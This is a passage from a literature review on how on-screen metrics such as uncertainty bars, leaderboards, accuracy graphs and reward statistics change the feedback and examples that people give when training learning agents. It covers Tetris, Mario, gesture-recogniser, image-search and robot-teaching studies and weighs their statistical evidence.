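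The late feedback may also have been honest and still done harm. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, noted that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before. Online participants watched a virtual dog walk to a goal and rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the final round every dog took the same mediocre route. People whose dog had previously behaved badly gave its first step an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 among those whose dog had taken the mediocre route all along, and −10.8 among those whose dog had taken the best route. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this work as showing that feedback depends on the agent's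 current behaviour.

TAMER treats each judgment as a fixed value for the placement, so it can unlearn a behavior when the trainer's standards change. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, and later taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, and they rewarded it once. That single reward was far below the agent's estimate for staying still, so the estimate fell and the robot moved forward.

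The same could happen in Tetris, where repeated presses add up. If an agent has learned to expect +3 for a good placement and the trainer presses the approval key only once, the error is 1 − 3 = −2, and the agent's estimate falls. One press shortens the uncertainty bar as much as three do, so a trainer who wanted to keep the bar short had no reason to press more than once. People usually give less feedback as training goes on, which limits this problem, but the uncertainty group kept pressing for much longer than the others. Late feedback cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the group's average was already below the control group's early in training.

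The simulation also assumes that silence means a neutral opinion, which is often false. In two studies by Loftin and colleagues, trainers in 125 of 227 sessions usually rewarded correct actions and stayed silent after incorrect ones. In another 93 sessions, they usually responded to both. The researchers had sought out people with experience of dog training, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is common. Paid online workers responded to both in 85 percent of sessions with the dog. It is unclear which group the Tetris trainers resembled more.

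If a Tetris trainer stays silent about bad placements, the silence stands for a value closer to −1 than to 0. Random feedback on those placements then averages 0 when it should average −1, and giving more of it does not remove the error. Some of the harm in the simulation may therefore come from approving placements that the original trainer disliked. This weakens the case for ε = 0.25 but doesn't explain why the real agents did worse. If the bar had only prompted people to express disapproval they would otherwise have withheld, their agents should have improved.

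A number on the screen might also change how trainers use silence. Loftin and colleagues showed some trainers the percentage of the dog's behaviour that was correct. Feedback strategies did not differ significantly between these trainers, those who saw the ordinary screen and those whose dog cried out when punished (p = 0.35). But each condition had only about 50 sessions, and the number measured performance, so a display of uncertainty could still have a different effect.

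Finally, the agents may have differed by chance, since the difference in their final scores was not significant. The analysis of board shapes included no significance test. Chance should be the default explanation for the lower scores until someone repeats the experiment.

### Telling the explanations apart

Li and colleagues recorded the boards, placements and key presses, so most of the checks need no new trainers. A researcher could fit a model to each person's feedback on the first 300 pieces, before the groups diverged, and use it to predict which later placements that person would find good, bad or neutral. The explanations predict different things about the later feedback:

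| Explanation | Expected pattern in the records |
|---|---|
| Random presses to shorten the bar | Approval and disapproval equally common on neutral placements, few mistakes on clear ones |
| Divided attention | More wrong or late presses on clear placements too |
| Honest feedback that came too late | Consistent judgments, but fewer presses per placement |
| Silence that meant disapproval | Extra feedback mostly negative, and on bad placements |
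| Chance | No consistent difference in the quality of feedback |

The model would be rough, since it would rest on at most 300 judgments per person and people's standards change. A simpler check would be to retrain the uncertainty group's agents without the feedback given after piece 600. If they then played better, the late feedback had made their play worse, whether it was random or honest.

A new experiment could test whether trainers taught worse because the bar distracted them or because they wanted to shorten it. One group would have a third key, meaning "no opinion", that shortened the bar without changing the agent's weights. Trainers who would otherwise press keys at random to shorten the bar could use that key instead, and their agents should improve. Another group would see a bar that moved with every piece but did not respond to key presses. It would draw their attention just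 as often but give them no reason to press a key to change it. If their agents still did badly, divided attention would be the likelier cause.

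## Trainers who compete, and agents that play worse when feedback drops

Besides bar graphs, researchers have tried other ways to get more feedback from trainers. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, programmed an agent to play worse whenever its trainer's feedback dropped. Li and colleagues later ranked people's agents against those of their friends and relatives, in Tetris and then in a Mario game at a museum. Some of these experiments drew more feedback, though less reliably than their summaries suggest, and the evidence that any of them produced better agents is weak.

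### An agent that plays worse when its trainer goes quiet

Knox and colleagues first tested whether people train differently when they don't know they are training. Twenty-seven students knew that a Tetris agent was learning from their feedback, while another 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback and trained similar agents, although the researchers had suspected that people who knew they were teaching would stop giving feedback once the agent seemed good enough. On both measures, the data favoured no difference by a factor of more than four.

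These students pressed keys so often that an increase would have been hard to see, so the researchers changed the instructions for the next experiment. They had asked trainers to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. Now they asked trainers to press one if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent. Trainers gave feedback less often with the new wording, which suggests that instructions alone can change how much feedback people give.

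In the new experiment, three groups trained Tetris agents:

- The greedy group (19 people) had an ordinary TAMER agent, which always chose the placement with the highest predicted approval.
- The reactive group (30 people) had an agent that chose worse placements when its trainer's recent feedback became rare.
- The yoked group (30 people) had agents that also played badly at times, but each followed the feedback frequency of someone in the reactive group. Its bad play therefore had nothing to do with its own trainer's silence.

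The software calculated feedback frequency as a weighted average in which each placement counted five times as much as the one before it. If a trainer has judged every placement for a while, the frequency is 1. One placement without feedback lowers it to 0.2, a second lowers it to 0.04, and a single key press then raises it to about 0.8. The agent picked at random from five placements, ranging from the best to the worst in its own ranking, and was generally more likely to pick a bad one as the frequency fell.

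Bad play therefore worked much like the uncertainty bar, since the trainer could reduce it at once by pressing either key.

The greedy group trained better agents than the reactive group (p = 0.015) and the yoked group (p = 0.024), even though Knox and colleagues switched off the bad play before testing. They had expected the reactive group to give the most feedback and train the best agents, but the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups.

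The researchers found that the reactive group gave more feedback than the greedy group only when they restricted the analysis to successful trainers, whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines per game. The p-value for this difference was between 0.05 and 0.1. They reasoned that deliberate bad play is noticeable only if the agent can otherwise play well.

This selection alone could have produced the increase. It kept 16 of the 19 greedy trainers but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because the researchers dropped both members of a matched pair if either one failed. If the members of a pair succeeded independently, about 58 percent of the trainers in those other groups succeeded, compared with 84 percent in the greedy group. An agent that sometimes played badly on purpose was probably harder to teach, and the people who managed it may have been those who would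 have pressed keys most diligently anyway.

Later work has repeated the result without this qualification. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) summarises it as showing that the agent could draw more feedback but performed worse. The finding of more feedback comes from the 36 selected trainers, while the finding of worse performance comes from all 79. Performance did not differ significantly among the 36.

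Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the worse agents. The first is that bad placements teach an agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which helps little when it has to choose between the best two or three. Fitting those placements may even make a simple linear model less accurate for good ones. The second is that the bad play may have frustrated trainers, who then gave worse feedback. The researchers suggest replacing everyone's feedback with judgments from one fixed formula and retraining the agents. If the greedy group's agents still performed better, the cause would be the choice of placements rather than the quality of the judgments.

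### Leaderboards in Tetris

In the 2014 Facebook experiment, the leaderboard compared each trainer's agent with those of their Facebook friends and everyone else using the app. One group saw the leaderboard only if they opened the app. Another also got notifications about how their agent was doing relative to others. Judging from the p-values Li and colleagues report for their correlations, the first group had about 20 people and the second about 25, out of 85 in the experiment.

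People with a leaderboard trained for longer and gave feedback on more placements than people without one. Notifications raised the mean training time further but lowered the median, so a few very persistent trainers probably account for the higher mean.

The agents' average scores were also higher with a leaderboard, but averages are unreliable in Tetris because they depend heavily on how many of a group's agents learned to play at all. Of the 79 agents in the experiment by Knox and colleagues, 23 cleared no more than one line per game in a late test, while 47 cleared more than 100.

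The software counted how often trainers moved the mouse over the leaderboard's tabs, as a rough measure of their interest in it. These counts correlated strongly with the final agent's performance (r = 0.72 with the leaderboard alone, and 0.67 with notifications). This doesn't establish that looking at the leaderboard made people better trainers, because they may have checked it more when their agents were winning, or had more chances to check it because they trained for longer.

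Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback*, found that notifications made people train for longer without improving their agents. They suggest that some trainers were teaching a more complex behaviour that suited a different scoring system, possibly the one in commercial versions of Tetris, which gives extra points for clearing several lines at once. In the 2017 journal article, Li and colleagues instead conclude that notifications did improve learning, and that trainers with leaderboards taught agents that could do better under another scoring system. The trainers may well have had that system in mind, but this needs a new experiment, because researchers who choose a scoring system after seeing the results can often find one that favours their hypothesis.

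### Museum visitors training Mario

The experiment at the NEMO science museum was much larger. Visitors aged 6 to 72 came in groups of up to four, usually families or friends, and each trained their own Mario agent for up to 15 minutes in the same room. Mario earned 100 points for finishing a level and 1 for each coin or dead monster. He lost 10 points for dying and 0.01 for each time step.

Everyone saw a graph of their agent's scores. Two of the four conditions added a leaderboard with the first names, ranks and scores of the others in the group. In two conditions, one with the leaderboard and one without, the researchers told trainers that the agent would learn from their facial expressions as well as their key presses. In fact, all the agents learned from key presses alone.

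The researchers removed 63 of the 561 participants, leaving 498. The table gives the group sizes after these removals, with the p-values from the first published analysis, by Li and colleagues in 2015.

| Comparison | People | Amount of feedback | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard against none | 135 and 109 | More (p = 0.05) | Better (p = 0.30) |
| Leaderboard against none, all told about faces | 154 and 100 | More (p = 0.15) | Better (p = 0.21) |
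| Told about faces against not told | 100 and 109 | Similar | Worse (p = 0.21) |
| Told about faces against not told, all with leaderboard | 154 and 135 | Similar | Worse (p = 0.28) |

The effect sizes published with these p-values fit one-tailed tests, so two-tailed p-values would be about twice as large. The effects were also small. In the first comparison, a randomly chosen trainer with a leaderboard gave more feedback than one without about 56 percent of the time and trained the better agent about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

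Combining the two leaderboard comparisons gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.03 for the increase in feedback and 0.17 for the improvement in agent performance. Both values are probably too low, because the tests assume that trainers are independent, and relatives training in the same room affect one another. The 2020 article describes the increase in feedback as a nonsignificant trend during the first 1,000 time steps.

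*Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzed the data and reported a stronger result, that competition significantly improved the agents (p = 0.035) and helped the best trainers most (p = 0.01). According to the 2020 article, the researchers sorted agents by the highest level they usually reached, then compared them across and within these categories. Finishing a level is worth 100 points, so sorting this way removes most of the variation in scores and makes small differences easier to detect. But the level an agent reaches depends on the training. If the leaderboard moved some agents up a level, the same category would contain different kinds of trainers with and without the leaderboard, and comparing them could mislead. The simpler comparisons in the table do not have this problem, and they showed no significant improvement.

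Removing the 63 people could also hide harm caused by the leaderboard. Ten of them lacked parental consent, had never played the game, lost their connection or left early. The other 53 misunderstood the instructions, interrupted their relatives, or got stuck and rapidly alternated between approval and disapproval. Such rapid alternation is the kind of careless feedback that a visible metric might encourage. If the leaderboard made it more common, removing the people who did it would make the leaderboard look more helpful than it was.

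### What a rank can distort

Like the score graph, a rank is closely tied to the task, because the software calculates it from the agents' scores. But a trainer can also rise because someone else's agent gets worse, so trainers who want to win have a reason to distract their rivals. This is easy when siblings compete at neighboring tables. A rank also doesn't show how much better one agent is than another. The museum's leaderboard used only the latest game, because the researchers wanted names to move up and down more often. Two equally good agents would therefore swap places at random, and a trainer who took a drop in rank seriously might start to punish moves that had only been unlucky.

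Competition could even reduce feedback. At the museum, trainers could press the space bar to freeze what the agent had learned and let it keep playing. A trainer in first place might reasonably do this to avoid making a good agent worse.

Some museum trainers seem to have cared about things that neither the score nor the rank measured. Li and colleagues observed that people first taught Mario to run to the right, which finishes levels and earns the most points. Later, the trainers began to teach more complicated behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns nothing. To do that, they had to make Mario stop or turn back. Contrary to "you get what you measure", they lowered the scores on their own screens to teach something they apparently thought was part of playing well. They may not have considered their agents worse, even though the agents did worse by the researchers' measure.

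### Telling trainers that their faces count

The facial-expression conditions offer some evidence on whether divided attention makes people teach worse. The researchers expected the extra instruction to distract trainers from their key presses. Trainers pressed keys about as often as before, and their agents performed slightly but not significantly worse on average. The 2016 reanalysis found a significant harmful effect among female trainers, especially those under 13 (p = 0.008). The researchers looked at several combinations of age, sex and skill, so the finding could easily be due to chance.

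People told that their expressions mattered also moved their mouths more, and the leaderboard made almost the whole face more active. Both changes made the expressions easier to interpret. Li and colleagues trained a neural network on video recorded around each of 207,097 feedback signals to predict whether the signal was positive or negative. Its predictions were right 66 percent of the time for people with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, and 78 percent for people with both. Exaggeration changes the content of feedback, and in this case it made the feedback more useful.

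For the offline analysis in 2020, the researchers trained new agents on the network's predictions instead of the recorded key presses. In three of the four conditions, these agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the condition with both the leaderboard and the instruction, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the correct sign of every key press. The analysis has the same weakness as the Tetris simulation of random key presses, because it replays feedback that people gave to a different agent.

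### Judging a learner by its record

Trainers can see how well a learner has been doing even when the screen shows no number. In the virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people whose dog had behaved badly rated the same mediocre step significantly higher than either other group did (p < 0.01).

The researchers had also told participants beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", so the experiment can't separate the effect of watching the dog from the effect of the label. A score or rank is also such a label, so it might change trainers' judgments even if they weren't trying to improve it.

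MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is what it can expect from its usual behaviour. Suppose a bad route is worth 0, a mediocre one 5 and the best one 10. Starting on the mediocre route has an advantage of +5 for a dog that usually takes the bad route, −5 for one that usually takes the best route, and 0 for one that always takes the mediocre route.

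The ratings only partly fit this. The dogs that had been mediocre all along should have received ratings near zero, but their ratings were the lowest on average. Perhaps people lost patience with a dog that never improved.

Trainers' shifting standards might also help explain why Knox and colleagues' agents got worse. After a few deliberately bad placements, an ordinary one looks like an improvement, and a trainer may approve of it more strongly than it deserves. A leaderboard could have the opposite effect, because a rival's better agent makes the trainer's own look worse. Neither experiment tested for these effects.

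To handle such feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues developed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Approval makes an action more likely and disapproval makes it less likely, whereas TAMER stores feedback as a fixed value for the action. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, but TAMER failed at the two that combined simpler behaviours. COACH allows for standards that change, but it cannot detect when someone pressed a key only to change a number, so approval given for that reason would still make a bad action more likely.

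### Later work

Researchers now treat this dependence as a normal feature of human feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it "model dependency" and recommends measuring how interface design affects feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, agrees that an advantage describes such feedback better than a fixed reward does.

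*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) covers 50 people who rated agents in real time in three games, including bowling and hide-and-seek. Nearly identical behaviour got very different ratings at different moments. The paper interprets this as inconsistency, but the same pattern could arise if raters judged the agent against its recent behaviour.

Other work has tried to get better or more plentiful feedback without giving trainers a number to improve. *A Need for Speed*, by Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, adapted how fast the agent acted to help it learn from non-experts. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interface that lets people compare groups of behaviours instead of one pair at a time. In the same 21 minutes, users gave 86.7 percent more preferences on average with the new interface, and it produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions.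 Seven or more wins would happen about 17 percent of the time if the interfaces were equally good, so the improvement in policies is uncertain. The interface's advantage over bars and leaderboards is that it makes honest comparisons quicker to give without rewarding dishonest ones.

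## People who choose training examples while watching accuracy or uncertainty

The Tetris trainers judged boards that their agents had produced, but in many other systems the person supplies the examples. A musician might record and label gestures so that software can learn to label new ones. A visible number can then affect which examples exist, because someone who wants it to rise can add easy examples, delete difficult ones or switch to an easier task.

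In one image-search experiment, people who could see an accuracy graph worked longer without producing better models. In other experiments, people taught better when they could see specific mistakes the learner had made.

### Cross-validation accuracy

A recogniser that has memorised its training examples will label all of them correctly but may still fail on new ones. Cross-validation therefore tests a model only on examples it was not trained on. In the leave-one-out version, the software removes one example, trains a model on the rest, tests it on the one it removed, and repeats this for every example. Cross-validation accuracy is the share of these tests that the model gets right.

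Suppose a musician wants a sensor to play a quiet sound when they tilt it by less than 30 degrees, and a loud one when they tilt it further, up to 90. They train a recogniser with quiet examples at 5 and 20 degrees and loud ones at 32 and 60. It gives each new tilt the label of the nearest example, so it switches from quiet to loud at 26 degrees, halfway between 20 and 32, and is wrong only between 26 and 30.

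This is a fairly good recogniser, but its leave-one-out accuracy is 50 percent. When the software removes the quiet example at 20, the most similar one left is the loud example at 32, so the prediction is wrong. Removing the example at 32 causes the opposite error. Only the predictions for 5 and 60 are right.

The musician records 20 more examples, ten at almost exactly 5 degrees and ten at almost exactly 60. The training data contains near-identical examples, so the recogniser gets all 20 right. Accuracy rises to 22 out of 24, or 92 percent, but the recogniser still switches at 26 degrees and makes the same mistakes on stage.

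Cross-validation works well if the training examples are a fair sample of the inputs the system will receive later. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) argue in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* that this assumption is often unreasonable when people create their own examples, because they add examples to correct particular mistakes.

### Musicians training gesture recognisers

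Fiebrink and colleagues studied three groups of people using the Wekinator, a program for training models on live gestures. Users demonstrated a gesture, gave it a label or a sound setting, and trained a model in a few seconds. They could then compute the model's cross-validation accuracy or try the model out.

| | Composers | Students | Cellist |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | 21 | 1 |
| What they built | New digital instruments | A gesture classifier and an instrument each | Eight classifiers for bow movements |
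| Accuracy checks per task | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Live trials per task | The only method they used | 4.8 | 5.4 |

The cellist ran live trials partly because the researchers asked her to try out and rate every version of a model.

People saw the accuracy only if they asked for it, so these studies can't show what effect a permanent display would have. They do show that people may ignore a metric that has little to do with their goal. The composers wanted instruments that were complex and could surprise them, and accuracy measures neither of these qualities. Some composers added examples to make a model more complex.

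Five students commented on cross-validation, and they treated high accuracy as reliable evidence of a good model. One used the accuracy score to check their own skill at building models. Fiebrink and colleagues compare this student to people who try to raise accuracy for its own sake, but the student usually went on to try the model with different gestures, which is a sensible way to use the score.

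### When accuracy and the cellist's ratings disagreed

The cellist played with sensors on her bow and rated each model from 1 to 10. After the study, the researchers computed the cross-validation accuracy of every saved model and compared it with her ratings for the six tasks on which she had trained at least three versions. Accuracy and ratings were positively correlated for articulation (r = 0.93) and bow speed (r = 0.65), but negatively correlated for horizontal position (r = −0.59), vertical position (r = −0.44), bow direction (r = −0.74) and whether the bow was on the string (r = −0.50).

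The correlations are weak evidence. The cellist retrained an average of 3.7 times per task, so some of the correlations are probably based on three or four models. With three models, two unrelated measures would have a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about two-thirds of the time.

The mistakes the researchers found in the training data are more convincing. In an early version of the horizontal-position data, every example of one class had the wrong label. The model could easily learn this consistent error, and the test examples contained it too, so accuracy was high even though the model was useless. In the other three tasks, the cellist had probably varied something else along with the movement she was trying to teach. For example, if she had played all her up-bows on one string and all her down-bows on another, a model could have scored perfectly by recognising the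 string.

Cross-validation could not detect any of these problems. The cellist found them by playing, corrected the data, and eventually rated a model for each of the four tasks a 10. Her case shows how far a person could raise cross-validation accuracy without teaching the system anything useful, although she wasn't trying to raise it.

### Changing the examples or the task

Ten of the students said they had learned to give clearer examples. One advised tilting the sensor all the way instead of halfway. In the earlier example, a musician who followed this advice might record quiet sounds at 0 and 5 degrees and loud ones at 85 and 90. The leave-one-out accuracy would be 100 percent, but the recogniser would switch at 45 degrees and get every tilt between 30 and 45 wrong, making it much worse than the one that scored 50 percent. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) note that a good teacher of such a learner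 could instead provide the two examples closest to the true boundary. Tilts of 29 and 31 degrees would make the recogniser switch at exactly 30.

Exaggerated examples are fine, however, if the musician also exaggerates on stage. Twelve students changed which gestures they used, either because their first choice had failed or because a model responded to another gesture in an unexpectedly useful way. Several people likened searching for and practising gestures that worked to learning a traditional instrument. Someone who both trains and plays the instrument can reasonably adapt to it, but someone who trains a recogniser for other people usually can't, because those people will go on making the gestures it recognises poorly.

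The cellist also changed her own playing. One model kept confusing two bouncing strokes, ricochet and spiccato, and she realised that her spiccato was too much like her ricochet. After she corrected it, both the model and the sound of the cello improved. When a model could distinguish three bow speeds, she tried to teach one to distinguish five, although she would have stayed with three if she had only wanted high accuracy.

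She came closer to optimizing a number when she watched a display of the probability the model gave to each label. If the model chose the right label but gave fairly high probabilities to wrong ones, she was dissatisfied and usually added more training data. The display also helped her with a model for articulation that often chose the wrong label. She noticed that the probabilities for three of the strokes formed predictable patterns that simple code could turn into the right label.

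Testing the model on new gestures, performed as they will be on stage, separates useful learning from pursuit of a higher accuracy score. A change that raises accuracy on the recorded examples but not on the new gestures has improved only the score. The studies included no such test beyond the users' own trials, but all the students managed to use the software in their midterm performances.

### An accuracy graph that people tried to raise

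CueFlik, a web image search system, provides better evidence on displayed accuracy because some people used it with the display and others without. Users taught it a visual concept, such as "product photos", by picking images that did and did not fit, and it then ranked the search results by how well they matched the concept.

Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) tested two additions in *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*. One was a history panel that showed the images each model ranked highest beside a graph of each model's leave-one-out accuracy, updated after every action. The other let people undo changes and return to earlier models.

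In *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) report that people with a history panel spent more time and took more actions, but their models were no better overall. The paper explains that people seemed to treat accuracy as "a quantity to maximize" rather than a tool for judging a model. One participant admitted wanting "the graph to go up instead of concentrating on" the results.

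As with the Tetris uncertainty bar, people did more work and the learner did not improve. This is evidence that a measure of performance can distract people, provided it can diverge from performance on the task as easily as cross-validation accuracy can. But the panel contained images as well as the graph, and looking through it takes time, so the graph may not account for all the extra work. The evidence that people were trying to raise the accuracy figure comes from the researchers' observations and participants' remarks, not from a count of the examples they added for that purpose.

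Undo was more useful. People used it in 68 percent of the tasks where it was available, and they produced better final models in the same amount of time. The 2010 abstract reports this benefit only for difficult concepts. In an earlier CueFlik experiment, people often kept adding examples after a model stopped improving, and some saw it get worse but couldn't return to an earlier version. Undo makes such a decline easier to reverse, though people can still choose examples just to improve a metric.

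People who saw only the best- and worst-matching images trained significantly better models, with fewer examples and in less time, than people who saw the full ranking. Amershi and colleagues suggest that the full ranking drew attention to borderline images, which led people to correct minor inconsistencies and perhaps teach the system irrelevant details. In a later experiment, a small set of images chosen to cover the range of good and bad matches worked even better.

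In the same work, the researchers gave some users extra images to label, chosen because the system was unsure about them. In theory these should have been the most informative images, but they had no significant effect on people's ability to train models.

### Two kinds of uncertainty about cards

Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2022) tested whether seeing a classifier's uncertainty helps people choose their own training examples. In *Deep Learning Uncertainty in Machine Teaching*, non-experts trained a classifier to recognise images of cards and could see two measures of its uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training examples, so more examples can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image itself. For example, an image of two different cards side by side has no single correct label, however many examples the classifier is trained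 on.

Participants who relied on uncertainty to choose their examples did not significantly improve the classifier and were no better at predicting its answers. Those who used larger or more varied sets of examples gained a significantly better understanding of uncertainty, so participants seem to have learned more about the measure from exploring widely than from relying on it.

The result doesn't show that uncertainty is a useless guide. The study seems to compare people who chose different strategies, and those who turned to the uncertainty measure may have been the ones who were struggling. There is also no sign that their classifiers got worse, whereas the Tetris agents may have.

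One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that the most uncertain image is not always the most useful one. Participants could tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart in a few situations, such as when they put a hand next to a card or on top of it. A classifier trained without pictures of hands should be uncertain about them. Adding many such pictures could make it more certain, but would do little to help it tell one card from another. Sanchez and colleagues question whether people teaching a machine need to see both kinds of uncertainty.

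### Learners that reveal their next guess

A learner can also show what it would do in a particular case. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* with 87 online participants, who taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and those on an outer ring in the bin of the same shape. The teacher clicked on an object, and the software moved it to the correct bin. In the version with feedback, the character first moved to the bin where it expected the object to go.

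Each participant taught one of three kinds of learner, first without feedback and then with it. The researchers asked participants to give as few examples as they could.

| Learner | Final performance with feedback | Teacher's estimate of what it had learned |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference among rules | No significant change | More accurate for both rules |
| Strong initial preference for the closest bin | Better | No significant change |
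| Unable to take shape into account | Worse | More accurate for the shape rule |

Feedback improved the learner that started with an incorrect assumption. This learner kept predicting that outer objects would go into the closest bin, and teachers who saw this gave it more examples from the outer ring.

Teachers responded in the same way to the learner that could not use shape, and its performance fell. Huang and colleagues do not explain the fall in detail, but it probably happened because the extra examples contradicted the one rule the learner could learn. From those examples, a learner that cannot use shape can learn only that many objects do not go into the closest bin, so it may start to misplace inner objects too. Teachers gave correct examples in response to real mistakes, but the examples still made the learner worse. Teachers also gave significantly more examples before realising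 that it couldn't learn the task. The researchers consider that realisation more important than the lost performance, which is reasonable if the teacher can then replace the learner.

Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Practice alone doesn't explain the results very well, because it should also have helped people teach the other two learners. The statistical evidence is probably weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests, because successive measurements of the same learner are closely related. The analysis used more than 1,900 measurements from 87 people, apparently one after each example.

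For some participants, the character also moved more slowly when its confidence was lower. Adding this signal to the specific guess that teachers could already see made no significant difference to the learner's performance or to the examples people chose.

In a second study, 17 students taught a real robot that looked towards the bin it expected. Only nine realised what its gaze meant. Their teaching improved the robot's performance (p = 0.01), while the other eight did no better than before, despite also having practised. A display is unlikely to help someone who misreads it, but this study does not show that understanding the gaze caused the improvement, because people who work out what it means may also learn more from practice.

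### A percentage with and without examples of failure

Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) come closest to comparing a number with a more specific display. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, 26 people taught a simulated robot to reach two goals on a grid. After every five demonstrations, everyone saw the percentage of starting positions from which the robot would now reach a goal. One group also watched five sample runs, in which the robot succeeded about as often as it did overall.

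Everyone who watched the sample runs taught the robot to reach a goal from every position. In the group that saw only the percentage, six people used all ten sets of demonstrations, and four of those six still did not succeed. The group that watched sample runs also needed significantly fewer demonstrations and was better at predicting what the robot would do.

People who saw only the percentage knew that the robot was failing but not where. Some kept repeating similar demonstrations, and one gave up because the number did not change. A displayed metric can therefore lead people to teach less as well as more. The study does not show whether the percentage itself was harmful, because both groups saw it.

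The percentage also did not fully measure what people had to teach. They were told to demonstrate a route to a preferred goal if it was close enough, and otherwise to the second goal. The software counted a run as successful if it ended at any goal the person had demonstrated, so a robot that ignored the preference could still score 100 percent. Sample runs could reveal this mistake.

Gu and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by Sena and Howard, in which people watched a robot perform learned movements from various starting positions. Watching improved their teaching only if the movements showed how well the robot's learning generalised. It made no significant difference when the robot started from positions that people had already taught or had chosen themselves. Cross-validation accuracy has the same limitation because it also tests a learner only on cases that its teacher selected.

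The displays that helped in these experiments therefore showed people specific mistakes to correct. Teachers can see which starting position needs a demonstration from a sample run that ends in a wall, but not from a percentage. They also can't easily make a sample run look better without improving the robot, especially when the software picks the starting position.

### Uncertainty displayed where the robot needs help

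A display of uncertainty can be specific in the same way. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022), people taught a robot arm by pushing it through a task, and a plastic sleeve around the arm inflated wherever the robot was uncertain what to do. They taught faster and gave better demonstrations than people who saw the same information on a screen.

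An earlier account, *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021), explains that the researchers created the uncertainty by training the robot on five expert demonstrations of each cleaning task with either the first or the last segment left out. Participants guided the arm through the whole task once, felt where the sleeve inflated, and then demonstrated only the part they thought was missing.

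The uncertainty here reflected a real gap in the robot's knowledge, and participants knew how to fill it. Unlike the Tetris trainers, they could not reduce the uncertainty with a quick key press. They also had only one more demonstration to give, so they could not keep trying to lower the number after it had stopped being useful.

The experiment compared ways of presenting uncertainty, so it does not establish that showing uncertainty is better than showing nothing. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues later tested sleeves with three separate signals, and people did better when all three were near where they already held the arm. Part of the benefit may therefore come from not having to look away from the task.

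In the 2021 experiment, the researchers also scored teaching by how much it reduced the robot's uncertainty, the same quantity they had shown people. A clumsy but consistent demonstration of the missing segment might have scored well too. Having the robot clean the table by itself afterwards would be a better test.

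## Preference labels given with a reward statistic on the screen

A number on the screen can also change which of two clips an annotator prefers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) used this effect deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, to make people's choices easier for an algorithm to interpret.

If people do not choose in the way an algorithm's preference model assumes, the algorithm can draw the wrong conclusions from their labels. Researchers have often responded by looking for a more realistic model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's choices fit a given model by displaying a reward statistic, training people, or rewording the question. Labels often moved closer to the chosen model, and the learned rewards generally improved. But one group followed its model closely and still produced worse rewards than people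 who had received no intervention.

### Partial return and regret

The partial return of a path is the sum of the rewards along it, which is the total in Christiano and colleagues' preference model.

Regret is how much a path loses compared with the best possible play. If nothing in the environment is random,

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

V\*(start) is the most the agent could earn from where the path starts, and V\*(end) is the most it could still earn from where the path stops. A path of perfect moves has a regret of 0. Regret is closely related to the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues used to describe feedback. It is the sum of the moves' advantages with the sign reversed, but it compares each move with the best possible behaviour instead of the learner's usual behaviour.

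Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the game. Suppose the goal is five moves away, so the vehicle's highest possible score is 50 − 5 = 45. One three-move path goes away from the goal and picks up a coin, which then disappears. Another three-move path goes straight toward the goal.

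| | Coin path | Goal path |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 8 | 2 |
| Most the vehicle can still earn | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible final total | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 40 = 5 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that a person will choose the coin path about 73 percent of the time, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the goal path more than 99 percent of the time. If people do choose the goal path, an algorithm that assumes partial return may account for the rejected coin by giving coins a negative reward.

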